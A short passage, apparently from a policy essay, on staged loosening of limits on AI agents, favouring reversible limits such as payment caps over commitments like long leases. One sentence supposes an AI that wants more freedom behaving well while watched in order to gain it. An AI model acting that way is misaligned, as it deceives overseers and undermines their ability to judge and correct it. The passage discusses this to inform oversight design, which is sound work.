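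This rule will sometimes restrict harmless systems, which will hurt the businesses that use them. It can also fail to restrict harmful ones, because an AI that wants more freedom has good reason to behave well while the limits are tight. The developer should therefore loosen only the limits it could tighten again. It can lower a payment cap in an afternoon, but it can't easily undo a ten-year lease or a bank's reliance on an agent that handles most of its small-business customers.
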